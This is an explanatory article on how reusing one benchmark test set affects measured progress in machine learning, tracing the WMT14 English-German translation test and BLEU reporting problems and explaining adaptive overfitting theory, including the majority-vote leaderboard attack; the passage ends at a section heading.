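# Benchmark reuse: what happens to measured progress when a research field relies on one test set

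## How a shared test set measures progress

Benchmark reuse is the practice of scoring many successive models, often over years, on one fixed set of examples. Researchers usually measure progress this way in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from data. One group publishes examples with correct answers, other groups report how well their models do on them, and a new method counts as an advance if it beats the best earlier score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes such benchmarks as the dominant way to evaluate models and to coordinate research around shared problems. In machine translation, for example, researchers spent years comparing new systems on one set of English and German news sentences released in 2014 by WMT, a yearly workshop.

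Reusing a test set makes results comparable, since every model is tested on the same questions. But if thousands of researchers choose their methods by looking at scores on the same examples, the scores may come to reflect those examples more than the task. Some researchers think test sets become less reliable with reuse for this reason. Others find little sign of this in practice, and still others think the greater harm lies in what a field neglects when it relies on a single test.

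### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers usually divide their data into three parts. A program trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it answers most of the examples in the training set correctly. Researchers use the validation set to make decisions during development, such as how large the model should be, how long to train it, or which version to keep. The test set is a fixed collection of examples that researchers keep out of training and use to score the resulting model.

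Researchers hold examples back for testing because a model that memorised its training examples would score 100% on them and might fail on everything else. They want to know the model's population accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unlimited new examples from the source that produced the test set. Nobody can measure that directly, so they use the test score in its place. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, observe that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on this substitution. The US standards institute, NIST, makes the same distinction in its *New Report* (2026), where "benchmark accuracy" means performance on the questions in the set and "generalized accuracy" means performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models may differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

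A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a shared test set. Some leaderboards are just the table of earlier results that each new paper reprints and extends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter kind, run by the competition platform Kaggle. Kaggle divides the test examples into a public and a private part, and contestants submit predictions for all of them without knowing which are which. The leaderboard shows only the public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. Most academic benchmarks have had no private part. Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians recommended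 locking them in a vault.

### Sampling error

Even a test set that nobody has used before gives only an approximate answer, because it contains some examples and not others. Let *p* be a model's population accuracy and *n* the number of test examples. The model gets each example right with probability *p*, so its score on a single example, 1 or 0, has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent examples divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between test score and population accuracy:

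SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

In about 95% of cases, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of the population accuracy. Because *p* is unknown, researchers calculate the standard error from the observed score. For a model that scores 80% on 10,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 0.8 points. With 100 examples, both are ten times as large, at 4 points and about plus or minus 8 points. Small test sets are common. HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems for language models, has 164 items, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves half of them.

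The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but often they are not. Reading-comprehension tests include several questions about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. For one such test, DROP, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Grouping presumably has a similar effect when sentences come from the same news article, though the size of the effect will vary.

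A shared test set makes it easier to tell which of two models is better. Suppose two models score 80% and 81%. If each score came from its own 10,000 examples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.40² + 0.39²), or about 0.56 points. The 95% interval for the difference would be 1 ± 1.1 points, which includes zero. When both models are tested on the same 10,000 examples, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between their results on individual examples is 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. The interval narrows to 1 ± 0.8 points, which is enough to tell the models apart. A test set can therefore provide better evidence of which model is better than of how good either one is.

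### Why the model must not depend on the test set

A second condition for the formula is that the test examples must be independent of the model as well as of one another, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Reusing a benchmark makes this condition harder to meet.

Any test set will, by chance, slightly overstate the accuracy of some models and understate that of others. For a model fixed in advance, the two errors are about equally likely, and the confidence interval allows for both. But when somebody picks a model because it scored well, its score is more likely to be too high. If 20 versions of a model each had a population accuracy of exactly 80%, and their chance errors on a test set of 10,000 examples were independent, the best version would score around 80.7% on average. A researcher who reported that score would be claiming a 0.7-point improvement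 that does not exist. Versions of one model share most of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller. But the researcher may then build the next 20 versions on the lucky one, and other groups may copy its settings.

Adaptive overfitting occurs when a test score rises above population accuracy because people chose or changed models in response to earlier scores on the same test set. Roelofs and colleagues note that practitioners often undermine the independence assumption by selecting models and tuning settings on the test score. A validation set is meant for these choices, so that the test set can remain independent of them. Once researchers use the test set to make these choices, it becomes a validation set, and they have no untouched examples left to check its scores against.

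### What a BLEU point means

Accuracy suits tasks in which each answer is right or wrong, but not translation, because a sentence has many good translations. For most of the relevant period, researchers scored translation systems with BLEU, an automatic measure from 2002 that compares a system's output with a human reference translation.

BLEU counts what share of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, then lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference, since a system could otherwise do well by translating only the easy words. If the reference reads "the minister left the meeting early" and a system produces "the minister left the talks early", five of the six single words match, three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the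 three sequences of four. The product is 1/12, and its fourth root is about 0.54. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, one reasonable synonym has lowered the score from 100 to 54. In practice, BLEU pools the counts over the whole test set, which reduces the effect of such mismatches but does not remove it.

A gain of one BLEU point means somewhat more overlap with one particular set of reference translations. It does not mean that one more sentence in a hundred is correct, and readers may not notice any difference. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) compared score differences with human ratings of systems from WMT 2019. Differences of one to two points, the size that most papers reported, matched a real improvement according to human judges only about half the time. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) used a weaker test on a much larger collection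 of 6,530 system pairs, checking only whether the system with the higher BLEU score was also the one human judges preferred. They estimated about 65% agreement at a difference of 1.06 points and 80% at 2.34, compared with 50% expected by chance.

These averages hide a large difference between two uses of the measure. Kocmi and colleagues found that a two-point gain matches human preference about 90% of the time when a group compares an improved system with its own baseline, but about 55% of the time when the systems are unrelated and come from different teams. Leaderboards that collect results from many laboratories routinely compare unrelated systems.

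BLEU scores also depend on how they are computed. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one German-to-English system at anywhere from 31.2 to 33.0 points, depending only on how the text was split into words before counting. Many papers did not report which procedure they had used, and the WMT14 English-German set itself circulates in two versions of different length. Some apparent progress on a shared test set may therefore come from differences in scoring or in the version of the test set. The standard error formula for accuracy does not apply to BLEU, because BLEU is not an average of right and wrong answers. Researchers instead estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing sentences from the test set at random, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies.

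### Why a score can fall on new data

The obvious way to check an old test set is to score the same models on new examples that played no part in building or choosing those models. If the scores fall by more than sampling error can account for, there are three possible explanations.

Hiding the test questions does not by itself prevent adaptive overfitting, because a developer can overfit to the test set using only the returned scores. The developer can submit many versions of a model and keep those that score highest.

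Contamination is the presence of test examples, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone looking at a score or seeking an advantage. For example, when a language model is trained on text gathered from the web, that text may accidentally include a published test set. Scoring a model can also leak the questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the company that runs it. *Position* (2025), which favours time-limited AI competitions over fixed test sets, draws the strict conclusion that test data counts as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model in this way.

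The remaining possible explanation is that the old score was sound and the new examples are harder. A distribution gap is the part of a score difference that arises because two test sets came from different sources or procedures. News from 2019 has different topics and names than news from 2014, and two teams that follow the same written instructions may discard different examples as unclear.

Recht and colleagues separate these influences with a short piece of algebra. They state it in error rates; in terms of accuracy it reads:

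old score − new score = (old score − population accuracy on the old source) + (population accuracy on the old source − population accuracy on the new source) + (population accuracy on the new source − new score)

The drop in a model's accuracy from an old test set to a new one has three parts. The adaptivity gap is the model's score on the old test set minus its population accuracy on the old source. The distribution gap is its population accuracy on the old source minus that on the new source. The third part, called the "generalization gap", is sampling error on the new test set. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test set and 83.5% on the new one, and its population accuracy is 88% on the old source and 83% on the new. The drop of 6.5 points then consists of an adaptivity gap of 2 points, a distribution gap of 5, and a sampling error of −0.5, which is negative because the model scored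 above its population accuracy on the new source.

The adaptivity gap in the equation covers everything that separates the old score from population accuracy on the old source, including contamination and ordinary luck on the old test set. Only the two scores are observable, and one model's scores are not enough to determine the size of each gap. An adaptivity gap of 6 points and a distribution gap of 1 would produce the same 90% and 83.5%.

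Recht and colleagues compare the scores of many models of different ages on an old test set and a new one. Later models have usually benefited from more tuning on the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores on it more. Suppose a later model scores 90% on the old test set and 83.5% on the new one, and an earlier model scores 84% on the old one. If the earlier model scores 83% on the new test set, the later model's lead has shrunk from 6 points to half a point, and adaptive overfitting is a likely cause. If the earlier model scores 75%, the lead has grown to 8.5 points, and harder examples are the more likely reason both scores fell, as Recht and colleagues concluded for the image collection ImageNet. They acknowledge that the comparison would not reveal overfitting if reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount.

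### Absolute scores and rankings

Whether a test set still works depends on what it is used for. If it is used to estimate accuracy, the absolute score must be right: a model that scores 90% on the test set should also get about 90% of new examples right. If it is used to compare models, the ranking must be right, so that the model with the higher score is the better one. A hospital that wants to know how often a system will misread a scan needs an accurate absolute score, while a researcher choosing between two training methods often needs only a correct ranking.

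A test set can rank models correctly even when their absolute scores are wrong, and the reverse can also happen. If every model loses 10 points on new data, the original scores were far too high but the ranking was correct. If two models that scored 90.0% and 89.8% change places, the ranking was wrong even though the scores were nearly right. In an intermediate case, the models keep their order but the gaps between them shrink, which means the field has improved by less than its published scores suggest.

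Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they have tended to carry over from one dataset to another where absolute scores have not. Inflation that raises all models' scores equally leaves the ranking intact, but contamination is likely to be uneven, since developers train their models on different collections of text. The weaker of two models can then rank higher because its training data included more of the test.

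## How WMT14 English-German became the standard test in machine translation

The WMT14 English-German test set, also called newstest2014, was created for a single competition. WMT has issued new test sets every year since, but into the 2020s researchers commonly reported how new translation methods scored on the 2014 set. Reusing it was a sensible way to compare their work with published results, but the scores were often not comparable because researchers computed BLEU differently, trained their systems on different data or used different versions of the test set.

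### A test set for one competition

*Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers made the set of 3,003 sentence pairs. They took about 1,500 sentences from English-language news sites and about 1,500 from German-language ones, and professional translators translated each sentence into the other language. About half the English input to an English-German system is therefore itself a translation. In earlier years the organisers had drawn equally on six languages, so most English-German pairs came from a third language such as Czech. The 2014 set suited this language pair better, but it was rather narrow, as nearly half of its 96 German articles came from two regional newspapers, the *Schwarzwälder Bote* and the *Südkurier*.

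WMT promised entrants a "shared, unseen test set of news stories" and suggested that they use the 2013 set during development. It also supplied training data, which for English and German came to about 4.5 million sentence pairs, mostly from web pages and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Entrants could add other data if they said so. WMT was mainly interested in systems that used only the supplied data, because comparing them would test the methods rather than the data.

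Bojar and colleagues based the official ranking on human judgments rather than BLEU because they considered automatic measures "an imperfect substitute for human assessments". The judges ranked the output of five anonymous systems at a time, and if their judgments could not separate two of the 18 English-German systems, the organisers declared a tie. Researchers who later adopted the test set usually dropped the human judging and the ties. WMT did want people to reuse its material, and one of its stated aims was to spread common test sets together with published scores.

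The test set has existed in two versions from the start. According to Post, the organisers found problems in the English-German data during the evaluation and removed about a tenth of it, leaving 2,737 sentences. They later corrected the problems and released the full set, which has 3,003 sentences by the workshop's count and 3,004 by Post's. No other language pair that year had two versions. Post writes that many researchers did not know about the second version and did not specify which they had used.

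### How neural translation took it up

The system that won in 2014 was phrase-based, which means it assembled translations from a large stock of phrase pairs. Researchers were only beginning to train neural networks to translate whole sentences, and they needed something to compare the networks with. The competition provided a public test set, fixed training data and a winning score.

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, trained on the 4.5 million sentence pairs, chose their settings on the 2013 set and tested on the 2,737-sentence version of newstest2014. The 2014 winner had scored 20.7 BLEU, and the best earlier neural system, which combined eight networks, had scored 21.6. Luong and colleagues reached 20.9 with one network and 23.0 with eight. Without any of its refinements, their single network scored 11.3. The refinements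 therefore added 9.6 points on the same data with the same scoring, a difference too large for any detail of text processing to explain.

They computed BLEU in two ways, one to match earlier neural papers and one to match the official WMT results, and also reported a score on the 2015 test set. Some of the best-known later papers dropped these extra checks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) tests on newstest2014 and uses the scoring script of the earlier neural papers, giving comparison with previous work as the reason for both choices.

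*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made the set hard to avoid. The paper introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. The larger of its two models scored 28.4 BLEU on newstest2014, about two points above the best published result, even counting combinations of several networks. The paper compares variants of the model on the 2013 set, as good practice requires. For example, the smaller model lost 0.9 points there with one "attention head" instead of eight. But anyone who wanted to improve on the Transformer now had to beat its score on newstest2014. By 2019 the set was also used outside translation research. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which compares hardware and software for training models, used BLEU on newstest2014 to measure translation quality.

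### The scores that followed

In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues trained the large Transformer on 128 graphics processors at once, with much larger batches of examples, and reached 29.3. Adding about 140 million sentence pairs from the web raised the score to 29.8. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) reports 35.0, far above any earlier score, after back-translation of 226 million German news sentences. In back-translation, researchers train a second system to translate German into English, then add its translations, paired with the original German, to the training data. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) later found that BLEU scores reflect the method's benefit mainly on test sentences whose source text is itself a translation. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le reported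 29.8 for a design that a computer search had found.

Three of these papers also give scores from SacreBLEU, a tool that Post released in 2018 so that everyone could compute BLEU the same way.

| Year | System | BLEU as reported | SacreBLEU | Training data, as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Eight attention-based networks | 23.0 | none given | WMT14 |
| 2017 | Transformer (large) | 28.4 | none given | WMT14, or WMT16 according to Ott and colleagues |
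| 2018 | Transformer, large batches | 29.3 | 28.6 | WMT16 |
| 2018 | The same with web data | 29.8 | 29.3 | WMT16 and 140 million web pairs |
| 2018 | Transformer, back-translation | 35.0 | 33.8 | WMT18 and 226 million German sentences |
| 2019 | Evolved Transformer | 29.8 | 29.2 | WMT18 |

SacreBLEU scores are lower than those in the first column by 0.5 points for one system and 1.2 points for another, so a reader cannot convert one kind of score into the other. Two systems that tie at 29.8 in the first column have different SacreBLEU scores.

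The training data are just as hard to identify. *Attention Is All You Need* describes its 4.5 million sentence pairs as WMT 2014 data, but Ott and colleagues, who set out to replicate that setup, describe them as WMT 2016 data. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* cites WMT 2017 for a set of about the same size, and So and colleagues write that they imitated the Transformer's setup with data from WMT 2018. These collections may overlap heavily, because WMT reused much of its training material from year to year, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell how much they differ.

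The safest comparisons in the table are between systems from the same paper. Ott and colleagues, for instance, gained 0.5 points from web data in their own scoring and 0.7 in SacreBLEU. The 28.6 for their basic system can also be compared with the 33.8 for back-translation, since both are SacreBLEU scores on the full version of the test set. But the difference does not isolate the effect of the method, because the back-translation system learned from far more text. An improvement of 5.2 points is at least unlikely to be an artefact of scoring, and it has some support from human judges, who ranked the back-translation group's combination of six such models first at WMT 2018.

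Most later steps were much smaller. On the public leaderboard in NLP-progress' *Machine translation*, the best score for a system without back-translation or proprietary data rose from 29.3 in 2018 to 30.1 in 2020, a gain of 0.8 points. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that human judges would often fail to confirm a difference of that size. The leaderboard also ranks these systems alongside the back-translation result and a score of 33.3 from a press release by DeepL, a translation company that trains on its own data.

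### A computer search for a better Transformer

A program found the Evolved Transformer by trying thousands of designs on WMT14 English-German, so adaptive overfitting is an obvious concern. How serious that concern is depends on which data the program used to choose among the designs.

So and colleagues started with a population of designs that included the original Transformer. Their search program repeatedly drew a random group from the population, took the best design in it and changed some of its components at random. It then trained the new design, measured its performance and used it to replace a weak member of the population. To save computing time, the program checked designs during training and continued only with those that did better than average. Of the 15,000 designs it tried, more than 13,000 failed the first check. The group then trained the best 20 in full and kept the one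 that performed best.

The researchers judged each design by its perplexity on the validation set, newstest2013. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about each next piece of the reference translation. A value of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. The researchers did not use newstest2014 in the search. For their headline result, they trained an enlarged version of the winning design three times, picked the run with the best validation BLEU and translated the test set once. The test set could have influenced the search only indirectly, because the search started from the Transformer, which researchers already favoured partly for its high score on newstest2014.

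The headline number is misleading for a different reason. At 29.8, the Evolved Transformer is 1.4 points above the original Transformer's 28.4, but the search for a new design accounts for only about 0.3 points of that gain. When So and colleagues retrained the old design with their own settings, at about the same size as the new one, it averaged 29.2. The new design averaged 29.5 under the same conditions. The increase from 29.5 to 29.8 came from picking the best of three runs, averaging the last 20 saved versions of the model and considering slightly more candidate translations.

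The group also tested the design on English-French and English-Czech, where it gained 0.6 points at the size used in the search and 0.1 at the larger size. These tests are not fully independent of the English-German one, because the WMT organisers had translated the same 1,500 English sentences into every language, so about half of the source text is the same in all three test sets. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) presents translation as "a proxy for sequence tasks in general", and the new design also predicted English text better than the old one.

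### Different scores for the same translation

BLEU counts matching words, so the score depends on how the texts are split into words. Post distinguishes two ways of splitting them. The scoring tool can split both the system's output and the reference translation by its own fixed rules, or researchers can split the texts themselves before running the tool. Papers call scores from the second method "tokenized BLEU", and these scores are comparable only between groups that prepared the reference in exactly the same way.

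Splitting hyphenated words can change a system's score. If the output and the reference both contain "rich-text", that counts as one match. After splitting, it counts as several, and an output with only half of the compound right gets partial credit. Post scored one system's English-to-German output from WMT 2017 at 25.8 with ordinary splitting, 26.1 with compounds split as well, and 26.6 with the official WMT procedure. That 0.8-point range is smaller than the 1.8 points he found for German to English, but it is as large as the leaderboard's entire gain between 2018 and 2020. Post had noticed the problem partly because an early version of his own software processed the reference and shifted his scores by half a point.

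The differences on newstest2014 itself could be larger still. In *Deprecation notice for get_ende_bleu.sh*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, kpu (2020) called Google's scoring script for this task harmful because it spread a non-standard way of computing BLEU. Martin Popel replied with scores from his attempt to reproduce the Transformer's published result. SacreBLEU gave 27.52 with its standard settings, 28.33 with a different rule for splitting words and punctuation, and 28.85 when it also ignored capitalization. Google's script gave 29.02. Popel added that even this script does not reproduce the published scores unless the user first replaces the quotation marks in the German reference.

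These scoring differences can create an apparent gain of 0.5 points where none exists. Suppose one group publishes a case-sensitive score of 28.33. A second group rebuilds the same system and adds a component that has no effect on the translations. It uses case-insensitive scoring, gets 28.85, and reports an improvement of 0.52 points over the 28.33 it copied from the first paper. If it had scored both systems the same way, it would have found no difference. Scoring differences can also hide a real improvement. If the new component raised the score by 0.5 points and the second group used SacreBLEU's standard settings, it would get about 28.0, compare that with 28.33, and conclude that the component had made the translations worse.

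No developer in this example has tuned anything on the test set, and the inflated result might not look suspicious. ByteDance warns of a similar case in the documentation for its translation toolkit, NeurST. Some papers report BLEU scores of 29 or more for the ordinary large Transformer on newstest2014, possibly because compound words were split twice. Such suspicions are difficult to check from the published text. Post tried to work out how seven well-cited papers, including *Attention Is All You Need*, had computed BLEU, and he could not be certain for four of them.

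SacreBLEU removes most of this freedom. Researchers give it ordinary, unsplit text, and it downloads the reference translation, applies the official WMT processing and prints a short code that records every setting and the version of newstest2014 used. This allows clearer reporting. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), for example, names both the tool and the 2,737-sentence version.

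### A survey of 769 papers

To find out how common such problems were, Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021). They searched the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics for titles containing "MT" or "translation", and kept the papers that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded which measures it used, whether humans had judged the translations, whether the researchers had tested for statistical significance and whether they had used SacreBLEU. They also recorded whether it compared its results with scores copied from earlier papers and, if so, whether all the systems had used the same data.

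BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used it alone, without another automatic measure or human judges. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% used only BLEU. Researchers proposed at least 108 new measures during the decade, each supposedly better than BLEU, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one that introduced them.

Copying scores from other papers was rare before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers did it, and many of them did not use SacreBLEU. Over the same two years, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems that used different data. To test how much a small difference in data can matter, Marie and colleagues trained English-German systems on WMT 2020 data and changed only the maximum sentence length. The system scored 30.9 with a limit of 120 word pieces per sentence and 26.6 with a limit of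 60. Papers rarely mention this filtering step.

Significance testing was most common in 2011, when 65% of papers did it, and fell sharply after 2016. The rise in copied scores probably contributed to the fall. Researchers usually test a difference between two systems by scoring both on the same random samples of the test sentences and counting how often the first one scores higher. They need both systems' translations to do this, and a score copied from a paper doesn't include them.

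Even a large difference in BLEU needs a significance test. In a deliberately absurd example, Marie and colleagues took the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system and replaced its last sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 37% of the test's random samples left out the altered sentence, and in those samples the two outputs were identical. Real differences are rarely so concentrated, but readers cannot tell from the size of a gap how many sentences produced it.

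In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers, or 17.4%, had all of these weaknesses. They relied only on BLEU, copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems with different data. The survey covers every language pair, so its percentages describe translation research in general, not work on newstest2014 in particular. It also leaves out machine learning conferences, where both the Transformer and the Evolved Transformer appeared. Marie and colleagues counted a paper as copying scores only if they had evidence that it did, so that count is more likely to be too low than too high. The count of significance tests may also be too low, because they assumed that a paper that did not mention a test had not done one.

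### Why researchers stayed with it

Marie and colleagues assume that researchers kept using BLEU partly to remain comparable with earlier work, and the same motive explains the continued use of newstest2014. The motive is reasonable, because a new method has to be compared with its rivals and rebuilding them takes a lot of computing power. The large Transformer took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors in 2017, and Ott and colleagues used 128. A university group that could not afford such experiments could still copy the published scores and see roughly where its own system stood. A group that tested only on the newest WMT set would have found few published scores for the methods it wanted to beat. Reviewers may also have put pressure on researchers to follow convention. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave results in another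 measure and none in BLEU.

The common test worked reasonably well for measuring large differences. Scores rose from about 21 points in 2014 to more than 28 in 2017, far more than text processing could have produced. The test worked poorly for the differences of a few tenths of a point that separated most later papers, which were the comparisons researchers said they needed it for. Researchers used the same test sentences, but often with different scoring or training data. In 2021, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* still compared its score of 29.7 with the Evolved Transformer's 29.8. The newest entry for the set on the NLP-progress leaderboard dates from 2020, although an outdated leaderboard is weak evidence that people have stopped using the test.

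Researchers could use newer test sets and still keep their results comparable with earlier work. Translating another 3,000 sentences with an existing system takes little extra work, and *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* gives results for every WMT English-German set from 2013 to 2017. Popel recommended that researchers also publish their systems' translations of the test set. Other groups could then score the old and new output with the same tool and test the difference for significance, without retraining the old system.

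## The view that repeated use wears a test set out

If every group had trained on the same data and scored its translations of newstest2014 in the same way, their results would have been comparable. The results could still have been too high, because researchers decided which methods to develop and publish partly based on scores on that test set. Theorists have calculated that, in the worst case, a thousand submissions to a test set of 10,000 examples can raise a score by ten points without any improvement in the model.

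Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the general study of the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They point out that classical statistical theory assumes analysts choose their questions before they see the data, whereas researchers choose each analysis based on the last one. They see this mismatch as one reason so many published findings turn out to be false. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), Hardt and Ullman call data science competitions an extreme example, because hundreds of people repeatedly test their methods on the same data.

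### Choosing the best of many models

Some inflation occurs even without feedback. If 20 models each had a population accuracy of 80% and their chance errors were independent, the best would score about 80.7% on 10,000 examples. The best of 1,000 such models would score about 81.3%, because the highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard errors, or 1.3 points, above the centre.

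This selection effect grows slowly. Even with a million models, the best score would be only about 81.9%. A standard bound explains why. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that its test score misses its population accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2*e*^(−2*ε*²*n*), where *n* is the number of examples. For *k* models, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is no more than the sum of the *k* separate probabilities:

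Pr(some score is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* · *e*^(−2*ε*²*n*)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for *ε* gives a margin that holds for all *k* scores at once, with 95% confidence:

*ε* = √( ln(40*k*) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Apart from constants, it grows with √(log *k* / *n*), where *k* is the number of models and *n* the number of examples. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues found with a more exact calculation that a test set of 50,000 images, the size of the one ImageNet researchers use, could score 257,397 models of about 76% accuracy, all to within one point, with 95% confidence.

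No scoring method can do much better than this in general. Blum and Hardt proved in *The Ladder* (2015) that when a leaderboard tracks the best of *k* models on *n* test examples, an error on the order of √(log *k* / *n*) is sometimes unavoidable, even if researchers fixed all the models in advance. But if the error were only that large, a large test set would not wear out in any realistic period, because the number of models it could score accurately would grow exponentially with the number of examples.

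### Why feedback makes it worse

The bound covers only models that researchers fixed before they saw any scores. Once a researcher has seen the first score, the second model may depend on it. A model can get any of 10,001 scores on a test set of 10,000 examples, from 0 correct to 10,000, and each score could lead the researcher to build a different second model. Each of those could lead to 10,001 different third models. Mania and colleagues use this count to show that a researcher with a fixed strategy might submit any of up to (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) models over *k* rounds.

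The researcher submits only *k* models, but the test set influences which ones. A valid bound therefore has to cover every model the researcher might have submitted. Replacing *k* in the formula with (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) turns log *k* into roughly *k* log *n*, so the error can grow with √(*k* log *n* / *n*). For 1,000 submissions to a test set of 10,000 examples, the margin widens from 2.3 percentage points to 68, which is too wide to be useful.

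A score can be accurate even without a guarantee, so showing that the danger is real requires describing a way of using feedback that produces a large error.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe such a method, which needs no knowledge of the task. Suppose that a leaderboard scores submissions on 10,000 yes-or-no items and keeps the answers secret. In a slightly stronger variant of their attack, a contestant proceeds as follows:

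1. The contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers and notes their scores. Most will be within a point of 50%.
2. The contestant reverses every list that scored below 50%, changing each yes to no and each no to yes. A list that scored 49.6% would now score 50.4%.
3. For each item, the contestant takes the majority answer among the 1,000 lists, and submits the result.

The final submission scores about 60% on the test set. The same procedure scores 50% on fresh data, because the contestant has learned nothing about the task. Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which leaves about 500 votes and a score of about 57%. The reversal used here follows a similar example by Dwork and colleagues.

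The figure of 60% comes from combining many very weak clues. A random list differs from 50% by 0.4 points on average, so after the reversals a typical list is right on 50.4% of the items. On any one item, about 504 of the 1,000 lists will give the right answer and 496 the wrong one, an expected lead of 8 votes. The lead varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32. Since the expected lead is a quarter of a standard deviation, the right answer wins the vote about 60% of the time.

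The same reasoning gives the general rule. With *n* items, a random list typically differs from 50% by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. Adding up *k* lists gives the right answer a lead proportional to *k*/√*n*, while the random variation in the vote grows only as √*k*. The ratio of the two is √(*k*/*n*), and as long as *k* is well below *n*, the score is approximately

test score ≈ 1/2 + (1/*π*) · √(*k*/*n*)

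Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore roughly doubles the inflation. The table below compares the attack with plain selection for a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no items, where every submission has a population accuracy of 50%.

| Random submissions | Best single submission, on average | Majority vote after reversals | 95% margin for models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | ±1.7 points |
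| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | ±2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | ±2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | ±2.5 points |

The attack uses feedback only once. The contestant could have written all 1,000 random lists before seeing any scores, so the bound for fixed models applies to them, and probably none of their scores is off by more than 2.3 points. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, and its score is off by ten points. Dwork and colleagues stress that a single round of adaptivity can cause this kind of failure.

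Researchers would also get an error of about √(*k*/*n*) if they cut a test set of *n* examples into *k* pieces and used each piece once, since a score based on *n*/*k* examples has a standard error of that order. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (Elder, 2016) makes the same comparison in terms of the amount of data required. In the worst case, then, reusing the whole test set is hardly more reliable than using a fresh set of *n*/*k* examples each time.

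Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance. A contestant can carry out the attack without knowing which labels count towards the public score.

The same arithmetic that applies to random guessing also applies to sensible-looking research. Mania and colleagues note that the guessing strategy resembles selective ensembling, in which researchers train many models, keep those that do well and combine their predictions. Dwork and colleagues give an example that looks like ordinary data analysis. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records and 1,000 attributes, all of them noise with a true average of zero. An analyst checks whether each attribute's average in the data is positive or negative, then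 combines the attributes using those signs. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the combined measure has a true average of zero but averages about 0.25 in the data. That is 25 standard errors from zero, so the result would look almost certain under an ordinary significance test even though it is false.

A contestant can also start from a good model. For this case, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, suggest treating *n* as the number of items that remain hard for the model. Suppose a model reliably answers 8,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no items and can only guess the other 2,000, so it scores about 90%. If the contestant varies only the guesses, 100 submissions are enough to raise the score to about 91.4%, and 1,000 raise it to about 94.3%, while population accuracy stays at 90%. When all 10,000 items are guesses,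 the same numbers of submissions add 3.2 and 10 points. The gains are smaller here because the contestant can improve only the answers to the 2,000 uncertain items.

### Why hiding the answers is not enough

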